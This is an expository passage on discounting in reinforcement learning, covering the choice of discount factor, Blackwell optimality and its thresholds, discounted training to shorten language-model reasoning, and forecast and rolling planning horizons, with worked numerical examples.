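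Suppose an agent with a true γ of 0.99 can take a reward of 5 now or enter a state that gives 1 per period, starting immediately. After each period, the state has a 30% chance of ending. Entering it is worth about 3.3, so the agent should take the 5. But if the agent has observed only five periods, there is a 17% chance that the state did not end after any of them. The agent would then estimate that the state lasts forever and is worth 100. With γ = 0.75, its estimate could never exceed 4, so it would always take the 5. But it would also refuse a state that did last forever, so the designer should raise γ as the agent gathers data.

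### Too low and too high in one experiment

Tessler and Mannor trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with eight different discount factors. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps, and they scored the robot by its undiscounted total reward. They also tested reward tweaking, in which a second network learns substitute rewards for the agent to maximise. The scores are averages over five training runs.

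| γ in training | Effective horizon | Ordinary rewards | Substitute rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With ordinary rewards, the score was highest at γ = 0.99 and fell on both sides. The drop at 0.995 was smaller than the variation between runs, so the best value may lie anywhere in that region. At lower values of γ, the robot ignored rewards that mattered for its total. At γ = 1, it was training for exactly the score that Tessler and Mannor measured, but its score was less than half of its score at 0.99.

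The usual explanation for setting γ below 1 is that it limits how far errors build up. The program calculates each value partly from its estimate of the next one, and an error shrinks each time the program passes it back a step. If every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error approaches 1 with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 1, it grows for as long as the task lasts.

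Substitute rewards let an agent with a low γ pursue an undiscounted goal. The simplest version divides the reward in period t by γ^t, which cancels the discounting. With γ = 0.7, the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) becomes (+4, −41.4, +126.5, −116.6). The present value of the new stream is −3, which equals the undiscounted total of the original, so the agent now refuses it. But this also restores the full influence of distant rewards, which may make learning unstable again.

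Another version adds part of the future value to the current reward, so the agent doesn't need to look far ahead. Calculating these rewards exactly requires already knowing the best policy, so Tessler and Mannor's network learned approximate ones by comparing stretches of the robot's past behaviour. This helped most between γ = 0.97 and 0.98. At γ = 0.99 the gain was within the variation between runs, and at γ = 1 there was no gain. The method also needs much more computation.

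### Learning at several discount factors

An agent can also learn values for several discount factors at once. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, from 2019, did this with a single neural network, partly so that an agent could discount hyperbolically. Hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential weights, as in Sozou's model, so a simple average of one policy's values over all γ between 0 and 1 gives that policy's hyperbolic value with k = 1. Learning the extra values often improved play in Atari games, even when the agent used only one discount factor to choose its moves.

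Values at several discount factors also contain information about when rewards will arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in two periods and a reward of 0.9 in one period are both worth 0.81. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 0.25 and 0.45, so an agent that estimates values at both discount factors can tell the two rewards apart.

An agent can recover a stream of four rewards from its values at four different discount factors. For example, the values +1.68, −0.24, +0.36 and −1.04 at γ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 fit only the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40). The agent can then work out the stream's value under any other discount function without learning again. But small errors in the values cause much larger errors in the rewards. If the agent overestimated the value at γ = 0.7 by 0.1, it would infer a stream of about (4.1, −30.4, 65.9, −42.8). Errors generally grow even more for longer streams.

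Animals may learn in a similar way. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better or worse than the animal expected, much like the error signal that many reinforcement learning programs use. Two 2025 papers in *Nature* reported that, in mice, different dopamine neurons discount future rewards at different rates. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues) found that a neuron's discount factor in one task was correlated with its factor in another, so the differences are probably properties of the cells themselves.

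In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues estimated the size and timing of expected rewards from the combined response of dopamine neurons to a cue. The estimated times correlated with how the animals behaved while waiting for the reward. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the brain uses the timing information.

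### Shortening a language model's reasoning

Discounting can also make a language model's answers shorter. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They multiplied this reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting.

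In theory, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises accuracy first and then, among equally accurate policies, uses the shortest reasoning for its correct answers. Suppose a model can solve 90% of problems with 400 tokens each or 88% with 200 tokens each. The more accurate method is better only if γ is above about 0.99989.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted | Mean tokens, discounted |
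|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

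The answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy usually changed little. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave answers 14% to 22% shorter on the same tests as Phi-4. The gains in accuracy are less certain than the reductions in length. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers. All four models are also small by 2026 standards, and larger models that reason for much longer may respond differently.

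Here γ is part of the goal, because the designer wants shorter answers, but Ayoub and colleagues chose its value by tuning. Of the values that kept training accuracy at least as high as it was without discounting, they picked the one that gave the shortest answers. This partly explains why accuracy held up, although they measured the final results on separate problems. With this method, the designer doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth, but tuning requires several training runs.

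Lowering γ too far reduced another small model's accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Discounting differs from a small fixed penalty per token when the model gets a problem wrong, although Ayoub and colleagues regard the two as equivalent in this setting. A wrong answer earns a reward of 0 at any length, so discounting gives the model no direct reason to shorten failed attempts. A fixed penalty would give it one, but might also teach it to give up early on hard problems.

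## Is there a choice that every sufficiently patient agent would make?

A designer who has no reason to discount may still need to pick a value of γ, and would prefer that the exact value not matter. For the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40), an agent refuses at any γ above 0.8, whether it is 0.81 or 0.9999. If every problem had such a threshold, the designer could ask what all sufficiently patient agents would do. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions has one. Two simpler criteria for patient agents, maximising the long-run average reward and comparing running totals, leave some choices undecided.

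### What the average leaves out

The average reward of a stream is its total over the first T periods, divided by T, in the limit as T grows. For the four-period stream it is 0, the same as for doing nothing, and it would still be 0 if the final loss were 40 million. An agent that loses 1 per period for a million periods before starting the best routine has the same average as an agent that starts the routine immediately.

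Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average reward can also jump when a policy barely changes. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per period while it stays in a state, and once it leaves, it can never return or receive any more reward. An agent that always stays averages 1 per period. If it leaves with a probability of 0.0001 per period, its average is 0, because it eventually leaves. With γ = 0.99, the same change lowers the discounted value only from 100 to 99.

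Dewanto and Gallagher explain how the two measures are related. When γ is close to 1, a policy's discounted value is approximately

average/(1 − γ) + bias,

and the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The bias measures what the policy gains or loses, relative to its average, before it settles into its long-run routine. For a stream that ends, the average is zero and the bias is the total. The four-period stream has the exact value

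PV(γ) = −3 + 25(1 − γ) − 58(1 − γ)² + 40(1 − γ)³.

As γ approaches 1, every term except −3 vanishes, so a sufficiently patient agent refuses.

Arthur Veinott used this kind of expansion in 1969 to define a series of increasingly strict criteria, now known as sensitive optimality. The agent compares averages first. If they are equal, it compares biases, then each later term of the expansion until it finds a difference. Veinott numbered the levels from −1. A policy is optimal at level d if its advantage over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)^d, never has a negative limit as γ approaches 1.

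| Difference stream | Average | Discounted value | Level that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in every period | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | −1 | accept |
| (+4, −29, +62, −40) | 0 | −3 + 25(1 − γ) − … | 0 | refuse |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 1 − γ | 1 | accept |
| (+1, −2, +1) | 0 | (1 − γ)² | 2 | accept |

The stream (+1, −1) is the difference between receiving 1 now and receiving it next period. An agent that goes beyond level 0 takes the 1 now, however patient it is, so its ranking does not treat all periods alike. The impossibility results of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra show that treating all periods alike is hard anyway.

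### When the running totals never settle

The overtaking criterion ranks one reward stream above another if the running total of their difference eventually stays positive. It needs no discount factor, but it cannot rank two streams if that total keeps changing sign.

Suppose an agent can choose either the endless stream of rewards +1, −1, +1, −1, … or a single reward of 1/2. The stream's running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it is alternately 1/2 ahead of the single reward and 1/2 behind it. Neither option stays ahead, so the overtaking criterion does not rank them. Both have a long-run average reward of zero, so comparing averages does not rank them either.

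A discounter can rank them. The endless stream is worth

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and tends to 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because a present value is an average of the running totals at different horizons. As γ approaches 1, the weights on neighbouring horizons become nearly equal, and half the totals are 1 and half are 0. The value is always slightly above 1/2, so every discounter prefers the endless stream to the single payment, though a very patient one hardly cares. If the single payment were 0.6, every agent with γ above 2/3 would take it.

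An MDP with two states can produce this stream. One state gives a reward of +1, the other gives −1, and the agent alternates between them. So the overtaking criterion can fail to pick a policy even in a tiny problem.

### Blackwell's theorem

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell's theorem guarantees at least one such policy in any finite MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof that first shows that two policies can swap ranks only finitely many times as the discount factor varies, and then uses the fact that there are finitely many policies.

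Fix a policy that assigns one action to each state. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation per state. For the two states that pay +1 and −1, the equations are

v₁ = 1 + γv₂ and v₂ = −1 + γv₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v₁ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ), as before. The solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as it is for any number of states, because Cramer's rule gives each unknown in a linear system as a ratio of two determinants, and here both determinants are polynomials in γ.

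The difference between the values of two policies that start from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials in γ. Its denominator is never zero for γ between 0 and 1, so the difference can change sign only at a root of the numerator. Unless the numerator is zero everywhere, it has finitely many roots, as with the present value of a finite stream, so the difference keeps the same sign as γ rises from the last root below 1 towards 1.

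A finite MDP has finitely many such policies. With ten states and three actions in each state, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, which make about 1.7 billion pairs to compare from each of the ten starting states. Each comparison has a last root below 1, or none. Let γ̄ be the largest of these last roots. It is below 1 because there are finitely many of them and each is below 1.

Finally, for any given γ, some policy of this simple kind is best from every state, even compared with policies that depend on the past. No comparison reverses above γ̄, so a policy that is best at some γ above γ̄ remains best at every higher discount factor and is therefore Blackwell optimal.

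*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same reasoning divides the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The four-period stream has four segments, and refusing is best in the last one. If a problem has several Blackwell optimal policies, the agent can follow any of them, because they have the same value at every γ, not only near 1. Their values are ratios of polynomials in γ, and two such ratios that agree on a whole segment agree everywhere.

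A Blackwell optimal policy always has the best possible average reward. The reverse is false, since accepting the four-period stream gives the same average reward as refusing it.

### How patient is patient enough?

No single discount factor is high enough for every problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a two-state example in which the agent can do nothing or pay 1 now to receive a small amount ε in every later period. Paying is worth −1 + εγ/(1 − γ), which is positive only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε). This threshold is about 0.990 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.9999 when ε is 0.0001. Equivalently, the agent should pay only if its discount rate is below ε, the investment's return per period.

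Distance can have the same effect as small rewards. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of ε per step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step. Walking is better only if γ^H is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, γ must be above about 0.9954 when H = 1,000, and above about 0.99995 when H = 100,000.

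Denis also warns that knowing this threshold may not help a program that estimates values imperfectly. At γ = 0.9955 and H = 1,000, staying is worth 2.22 and walking 2.44. If the program overestimated staying by 0.12 and underestimated walking by 0.12, it would stay, although walking has an average reward 100 times as high. An error of 0.12 is about 0.05% of the largest possible value at that γ. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 10 and walking 368, so the same errors would not matter. A designer who wants the patient choice should therefore set γ well above the threshold if learning remains stable there.

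A policy that is best at one high discount factor may still not be Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate this with a choice among three streams:

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value | Value as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 | 0.89 |

Action B is better than A when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. From 1/2 upwards, no action is better than A, so A is Blackwell optimal. But C is as good as A at γ = 3/4, and worse than A at every other γ. An agent that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may therefore choose C, which is not Blackwell optimal, even though 3/4 is well above 1/2.

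This tie occurs at a single value of γ, so a designer is unlikely to choose it exactly. But the difference between A and C is tiny near the tie (C is worse by less than 0.0002 at γ = 0.76), so a program with small errors could choose C over a range of discount factors.

Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore distinguish two thresholds for the discount factor. Above the lower one, which is 1/2 in this example, a Blackwell optimal policy is always among the best. Above the higher one, 3/4, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, every best policy is Blackwell optimal. They say that earlier writers, including Dewanto and Gallagher, overlooked the difference. The higher threshold always exists, because γ̄ from the proof of Blackwell's theorem is at least as high.

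Trying a few large values of γ can't establish that an agent has passed the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of points between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with two policies in which the best policy switches at exactly those points. If the points are 0.5 and 0.9995, one policy is best at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but the other is best at every γ above 0.9995.

### Limits on the threshold

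To be sure of passing the threshold, a designer needs an upper limit on it that depends only on the size of the problem and its numbers. Andersson and Miltersen derived one in 2009 for a class of two-player games that includes all finite MDPs. Grand-Clément and Petrik later derived another for MDPs. They showed that the threshold is at most the root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together, so the threshold must be at least some minimum distance below 1. This limit is extremely conservative. The four-period stream needs five states, one for each period and one for afterwards. For that many states and rewards up to 62, their formula requires an effective horizon of more than 10⁵⁸ periods, while just over five periods is enough for the stream.

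Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, obtained much tighter limits. If a policy isn't best at a given γ, some change to its action in a single state improves it, so they only needed to compare policies that differ in one state. This leads to simpler polynomials. They also worked with the discount rate r instead of γ, so they had to bound the roots' distance from 0 instead of 1.

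A bound by the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy then gives a discount rate below which no reversal can occur. Suppose a polynomial in r has whole-number coefficients, none larger than H in size, and a non-zero constant term. The constant term is then at least 1 in size. If r is positive but less than 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in size, so they cannot cancel the constant term and the polynomial has no root in that range. For the four-period stream the polynomial is 4r³ − 17r² + 16r − 3, so H is 17 and no reversal can occur at a discount rate below 1/34, or about 2.9%. The lowest actual reversal is at 25%.

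The general theorem covers an MDP with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Every policy that is best at a positive discount rate below

1 / [4W × M^(n−1) × C(n + 1, k)]

is Blackwell optimal. Here k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down if necessary, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five states, rewards up to 62 and no randomness (M = 1), the limit is 1/4,960. It is lower than 1/34 because it must hold for every problem of this size.

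With randomness, the required patience can be enormous. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with an example that resembles a lottery. At the start, the agent can do nothing or accept a negative reward to attempt to pass through a chain of states. Each step succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. At the end of the chain, it receives a reward of 1 per period forever. With ten states, M = 10 and a reward of −1 per attempt, an attempt succeeds once in a billion times. An attempt is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is about a billion periods or more. The theorem's limit for problems of this size is about 1.8 trillion periods.

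In general, the example shows that the required horizon can be at least (2W − 1) × M^(n−1). This has the same power of M as the theorem's limit but lacks the factor C(n + 1, k), which roughly doubles with each extra state. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open whether some harder example needs that factor.

If nothing is random, the agent can do with much less patience, especially if it wants only the first few levels of sensitive optimality. For a problem with 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the theorems of Allamigeon and colleagues guarantee the following:

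| What the agent wants | Effective horizon that is always enough |
|---|---|
| Best average (level −1) | about 667,000 periods |
| Best bias as well (level 0) | about 16 million |
| Best next term as well (level 1) | about 317 million |
| Blackwell optimality, by the general theorem | about 8 × 10²⁹ |

In a problem with n states, an agent that is optimal at level n − 2 is also Blackwell optimal, according to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025). Allamigeon and colleagues prove that without randomness a level of the order of √n is enough when W is fixed. The horizon needed for Blackwell optimality then grows no faster than e^(c√n log n), and they construct problems in which it grows at least as fast as e^(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c and c′ are constants. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than 2ⁿ, so the worst-case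 horizon does too.

### One decision-maker or two

A Blackwell optimal policy can still be computed when the horizon is 10²⁹ periods. A discount factor that close to 1 takes only about 30 digits to write down. Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, can find the best policy for a discounted MDP in time that grows with the number of digits, not with the horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to show that a computer can find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

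An older method avoids choosing γ. It solves a nested series of linear programs, first for the average reward, then for the bias, then for the later terms. Michael O'Sullivan and Veinott showed in 2017 that this also takes polynomial time. For a problem with n states, it solves three linear programs at each of n + 1 levels, so ten states require 33. Grand-Clément and Petrik considered the method hard to implement and knew of no available program that used it.

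In a two-player stochastic game with perfect information, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Blackwell optimal policies still exist for both players, and the limits of Allamigeon and colleagues apply here too. But nobody knows whether a computer can always find such policies in polynomial time. The known bound on the number of steps in strategy iteration, a standard method for discounted games, grows with the effective horizon, and the horizon needed for Blackwell optimality can grow exponentially with the number of states.

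### A stream with no patient verdict

Suppose an agent can accept an endless stream of rewards or receive nothing. The reward in each period is +1 for one period, then −1 for two, +1 for four, −1 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. Should a patient agent accept the stream?

| After block | Periods so far | Running total | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.00 |
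| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | +3 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 15 | −5 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 31 | +11 | +0.35 |
| 6 | 63 | −21 | −0.33 |

Each new block is long enough to outweigh everything before it. The average keeps swinging between about +1/3 and −1/3, so the long-run average does not exist. The running total also keeps changing sign, with larger swings each time, so the overtaking criterion does not determine a choice either.

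Discounting resolved the alternating stream +1, −1, +1, −1, but it doesn't resolve this one:

| γ | Effective horizon | Discounted value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | +1.36 | accept |
| 0.9975 | 400 | −1.71 | refuse |
| 0.99875 | 798 | +4.41 | accept |
| 0.99937 | 1,596 | −7.81 | refuse |

Each row uses the square root of the γ above it, which roughly doubles the effective horizon. To see that the reversals never stop, define

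h(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + …

Adding up the blocks gives a discounted value of (2h(γ) − γ)/(γ(1 − γ)), so the agent accepts when h(γ) is more than γ/2 and refuses when it is less. From the definition, h(√γ) = √γ − h(γ). Taking the square root twice therefore gives

h(γ^(1/4)) = h(γ) + γ^(1/4) − γ^(1/2),

which is greater than h(γ). At γ = 0.995, h is about 0.5009. It is higher still at 0.995^(1/4), 0.995^(1/16) and so on. Since γ/2 is always below 0.5, the agent accepts at all these points. At the square root of any of them, h is less than √γ − 0.5009, which is below √γ/2, so the agent refuses. Both kinds of point come as close to 1 as we like, and no amount of patience settles the choice.

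An agent could still decide by adopting an attitude unrelated to patience. A pessimist, for example, might judge a stream by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning. That level is −1/3 here, so the pessimist would refuse. But the pessimist would also refuse the stream with all its signs reversed, because that stream's average also keeps returning to a lowest level of −1/3.

The example breaks only one assumption of Blackwell's theorem, that the number of states is finite. The rewards are at most 1 in size, nothing is random, and the agent chooses once between two actions. But the state must record how much of the current block remains, and the blocks grow without limit, so the process needs infinitely many states. The values then need not be ratios of polynomials, and their differences can have infinitely many roots that approach 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a Blackwell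 optimal policy may fail to exist when there are infinitely many states or infinitely many actions.

An agent in a finite MDP could produce the same stream by following a policy with unlimited memory. For example, if a single state offered actions that pay +1 and −1, the agent could alternate between them in ever longer blocks. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, because choosing +1 every time would be better at every γ. The theorem guarantees that sufficiently patient agents share a best policy, but not that they agree on how to rank every pair of policies.

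If the stream ended after some number of blocks, a finite MDP could produce it, and all sufficiently patient agents would make the same choice, which would depend on which block came last. The total is −349,525 after 20 blocks, or about a million periods, so they should refuse, but it rises to +699,051 after 21 blocks, so they should then accept.

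## How far ahead must an agent look when rewards keep changing?

In an ordinary MDP, an action in a given state has the same expected reward on every date. Rewards that depend on electricity prices or wages can change over time, but we can still use an MDP if we add the date to the state. Neustroev, de Weerdt and Verzijlbergh (2019) do this in *Discovery of Optimal Solution Horizons in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. They replace a state s on date t with the pair (s, t), and every action leads to a pair with date t + 1. Because the date is now part of the state, the expected rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action.

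Including the day in the state makes the problem much larger. A machine with ten possible conditions has 10,000 states over 1,000 days, and infinitely many if there is no last day. Standard methods would then need infinitely many calculations, and Blackwell's theorem would no longer apply. The agent also never sees the same condition on the same day twice, so it can't learn a state's reward by returning to it. If the rewards repeat every week, the state only needs the condition and the weekday, and 70 states are enough. The state can also include forecasts, but *On Incorporating Forecasts into Linear State Space Model Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that it can usually hold only a few before the calculation becomes too large.

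Often the agent needs to choose only its first action now, because it can recalculate next period. It then has to know how many periods of rewards are enough to determine that action.

### A safe lead

Suppose rewards always lie between −1 and 1. For each possible first action, the agent finds the highest discounted total it can get over the next T periods. The lead is the gap between the best first action and the second best. Rewards after those T periods can add or subtract at most

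γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = γ^T/(1 − γ)

for either action. In the worst case they lower one total by this amount and raise the other by as much, so they can change the lead by at most 2γ^T/(1 − γ). Once the lead is larger than that, the first action is settled. Neustroev and colleagues credit Bès and Lasserre (1986) with a stopping rule of this kind.

| Lead | Periods needed, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
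|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 528 | 7,598 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 757 | 9,899 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 986 | 12,200 |

For a lead of 1, the agent must look about three effective horizons ahead at γ = 0.9 and nearly eight at γ = 0.999. If the lead is one tenth as large, the agent must look only about 22 periods further ahead at γ = 0.9 and 229 further at γ = 0.99.

So far the agent has known that the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) ends after period 3. Suppose instead that it knows only that no later difference will exceed 62 in size. With γ = 0.7, the stream is worth +0.36, and the agent must check 18 periods before it can safely accept, 14 of them after the stream's last reward. With γ = 0.9, it must check 61 periods before it can safely refuse.

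Using one limit for every date can make the agent look further ahead than necessary. If a single known week could bring a reward of 100 and all others at most 1, this rule would treat every week as if it could bring 100. Neustroev and colleagues let the limit vary with the date, which also covers rewards that grow without end, provided discounting outpaces the growth. They build on a 1989 test by Wallace Hopp, which tries every value the future could have at the end of the horizon and stops if all of them lead to the same first action. In simulations of when to replace worn equipment, the date-dependent limits nearly always settled the first action with a significantly shorter horizon.

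### When the first action stops mattering

The agent can look less far ahead if the effects of its first action wear off. Suppose it runs a machine that has a 20% chance of being replaced in each period, whatever the agent has done. After a replacement, the agent faces the same future whichever action it took first. A difference in reward t periods away therefore matters only if the machine hasn't been replaced by then, so its weight is 0.8^t × γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a lead of 1 is safe after 10 periods instead of 528. Even without discounting, 11 periods are enough.

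Mathematicians call this kind of forgetting ergodicity. In *A New Optimality Criterion for Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, Hopp, Bean and Smith (1987) proposed a criterion that relies on forecast horizons. They combined measures of discounting and ergodicity to show when the strategies it picks are also best by the discounted or the average criterion.

Suppose electricity will reach its highest possible price tomorrow evening, and a battery operator can sell all the stored energy then. The battery should be empty by the end of the evening, so later prices don't affect what the operator should do today. *How long is long enough?* (2024) considers an operator who commits to 24 hourly decisions at a time. It calls a planning horizon long enough if at least one best plan for those 24 hours remains best whatever prices do after the horizon. Any longer horizon is then long enough as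 well.

### Forecast horizons and ties

A horizon with this property is called a forecast horizon. Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues distinguish it from a solution horizon, a finite horizon that gives the right first action (*Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, 2005). An agent may have a solution horizon without being able to tell, because recognising it could require forecasts of the whole future.

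Whether a forecast horizon exists depends on what the agent assumes about later rewards. A strong horizon holds whatever those rewards are, while a weak one holds only if they meet some condition, such as a limit on their size. The 29 periods at γ = 0.9 are a weak horizon. In *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* (1988), Christian Bès and Suresh Sethi gave one conditional definition that covers both kinds and studied when such horizons exist under discounting.

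James Bean and Robert Smith proved in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* (1984) that some finite version of a discounted problem always has a best first action that is also best for the endless problem. They assumed that the agent has finitely many choices at each date and that costs grow no faster than some exponential. The agent can generally be sure of finding such a version from finite forecasts only if the best first action is unique.

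When options tie, there can be no finite forecast long enough to settle which is best. Suppose an agent must permanently choose one of two shops, and the forecasts for both are identical for the next 1,000 periods. A small difference in period 1,001 would decide the choice, and if there is none, a difference in period 1,002 might, and so on. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues say that such a problem is not well-posed. They give an algorithm that solves every well-posed problem in a certain class, even if several first actions tie.

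When two options are nearly tied, a forecast horizon exists but can be long. The four-period stream has a reversal point at γ = 0.8. If later differences can be as large as 62, the agent must check 18 periods at γ = 0.7, 36 at γ = 0.79 and 48 at γ = 0.799. At exactly 0.8, no number of periods is guaranteed to be enough. Bean and Smith showed that if the best plan eventually repeats in a cycle, that plan is unique for almost all interest rates, so exact ties should be rare in such problems.

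Ties also do limited harm. If the agent at γ = 0.8 has checked 40 periods and found no further differences, it loses at most 0.04 by choosing wrongly. An agent that will accept a small loss can therefore stop looking ahead after a fixed number of periods, even when it can't identify the best action.

### Turnpikes

If the rules never change, the agent doesn't need forecasts, but it may still want to know how short a horizon it can use. Jeremy Shapiro showed in 1968 that in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, any first action that is optimal for a sufficiently long finite horizon is also optimal for an infinite one. Economists call results like this turnpike theorems, because a driver on a long journey takes the turnpike (motorway) whatever the exact destination, and leaves it only near the end.

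Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1 per period, or spend one period without reward to move to a place where it receives 1.2 per period. With eight periods left it should stay, since staying is worth 5.70 and moving is worth 5.63. With nine or more left, it should move.

An agent that knows only that future rewards will lie between 0 and 1.2, not that the payments are constant, must check 48 periods before it can be certain that moving now is best. It needs that many because moving now is worth only 0.08 more than collecting 1 today and moving tomorrow. Nine periods is a solution horizon here, and 48 is a forecast horizon.

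### Planning again in every period

In rolling-horizon planning, the agent plans T periods ahead, takes the first action, and then repeats the process. The horizon may be too short to identify the best action at every step, so the agent can make repeated mistakes. In 1992, Jeffrey Alden and Robert Smith published bounds on the resulting loss for MDPs whose rules change over time.

A simple limit follows from the safe-lead argument. With rewards between −1 and 1, each choice can lose at most 2γ^T/(1 − γ). The agent makes such a choice in every period, so its total discounted loss is at most

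2γ^T/(1 − γ)².

The largest possible total is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. To keep its loss below 1% of this total, the agent must look 73 periods ahead at γ = 0.9 and 986 at γ = 0.99. If the owner has a 20% chance of replacing the machine each period, 30 periods are enough at γ = 0.99. Without discounting or forgetting, no finite horizon guarantees a loss this small, as we saw with the moving-horizon agent that postponed its reward forever.

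*Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) notes that a guarantee of this type can require a horizon so long that it defeats the purpose of planning in short stretches. It proposes choosing the horizon based on the current state, so that the agent looks far ahead only in states that require it.

Forecasts also cost money. In *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, Sethi and Sorger treat this cost as the main justification for rolling horizons. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 73 periods, all later rewards together cannot change a comparison by as much as 0.01, so an agent should not pay 0.01 to forecast them.

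### When looking further makes the choice worse

Looking further ahead can mislead even an agent that knows the exact rewards, for example if its horizon ends just before the loss of 40 in the four-period stream.

Information about a later date can also be less useful than information about an earlier one. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) considers an operator who uses thermal power to offset changes in offshore wind. Each hour's decision affects how much backup is available an hour later. A perfect forecast of the next six hours is worth at least as much as a perfect forecast of the next hour, because it includes the shorter forecast. But a perfect forecast of the sixth hour alone can be worth less, because it leaves out the next hour, which matters most for the current decision.

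Errors cause a different problem in games. A program that can't search to the end of a game estimates how good the positions at its search limit are. It then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest, a method called minimax. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, showed that searching deeper with minimax can make play worse, though researchers had taken it for granted that deeper search improves play.

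Nau simulated two kinds of game in which players take turns to divide a board and keep one part, until a single square decides the winner. In P-games, each square is a win or a loss at random. In N-games, the squares depend on a running score along the path of moves, so positions that follow from the same move tend to be alike. The program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one, and estimated a position by its share of favourable squares. These are the results with six moves left, from 3,200 games per column:

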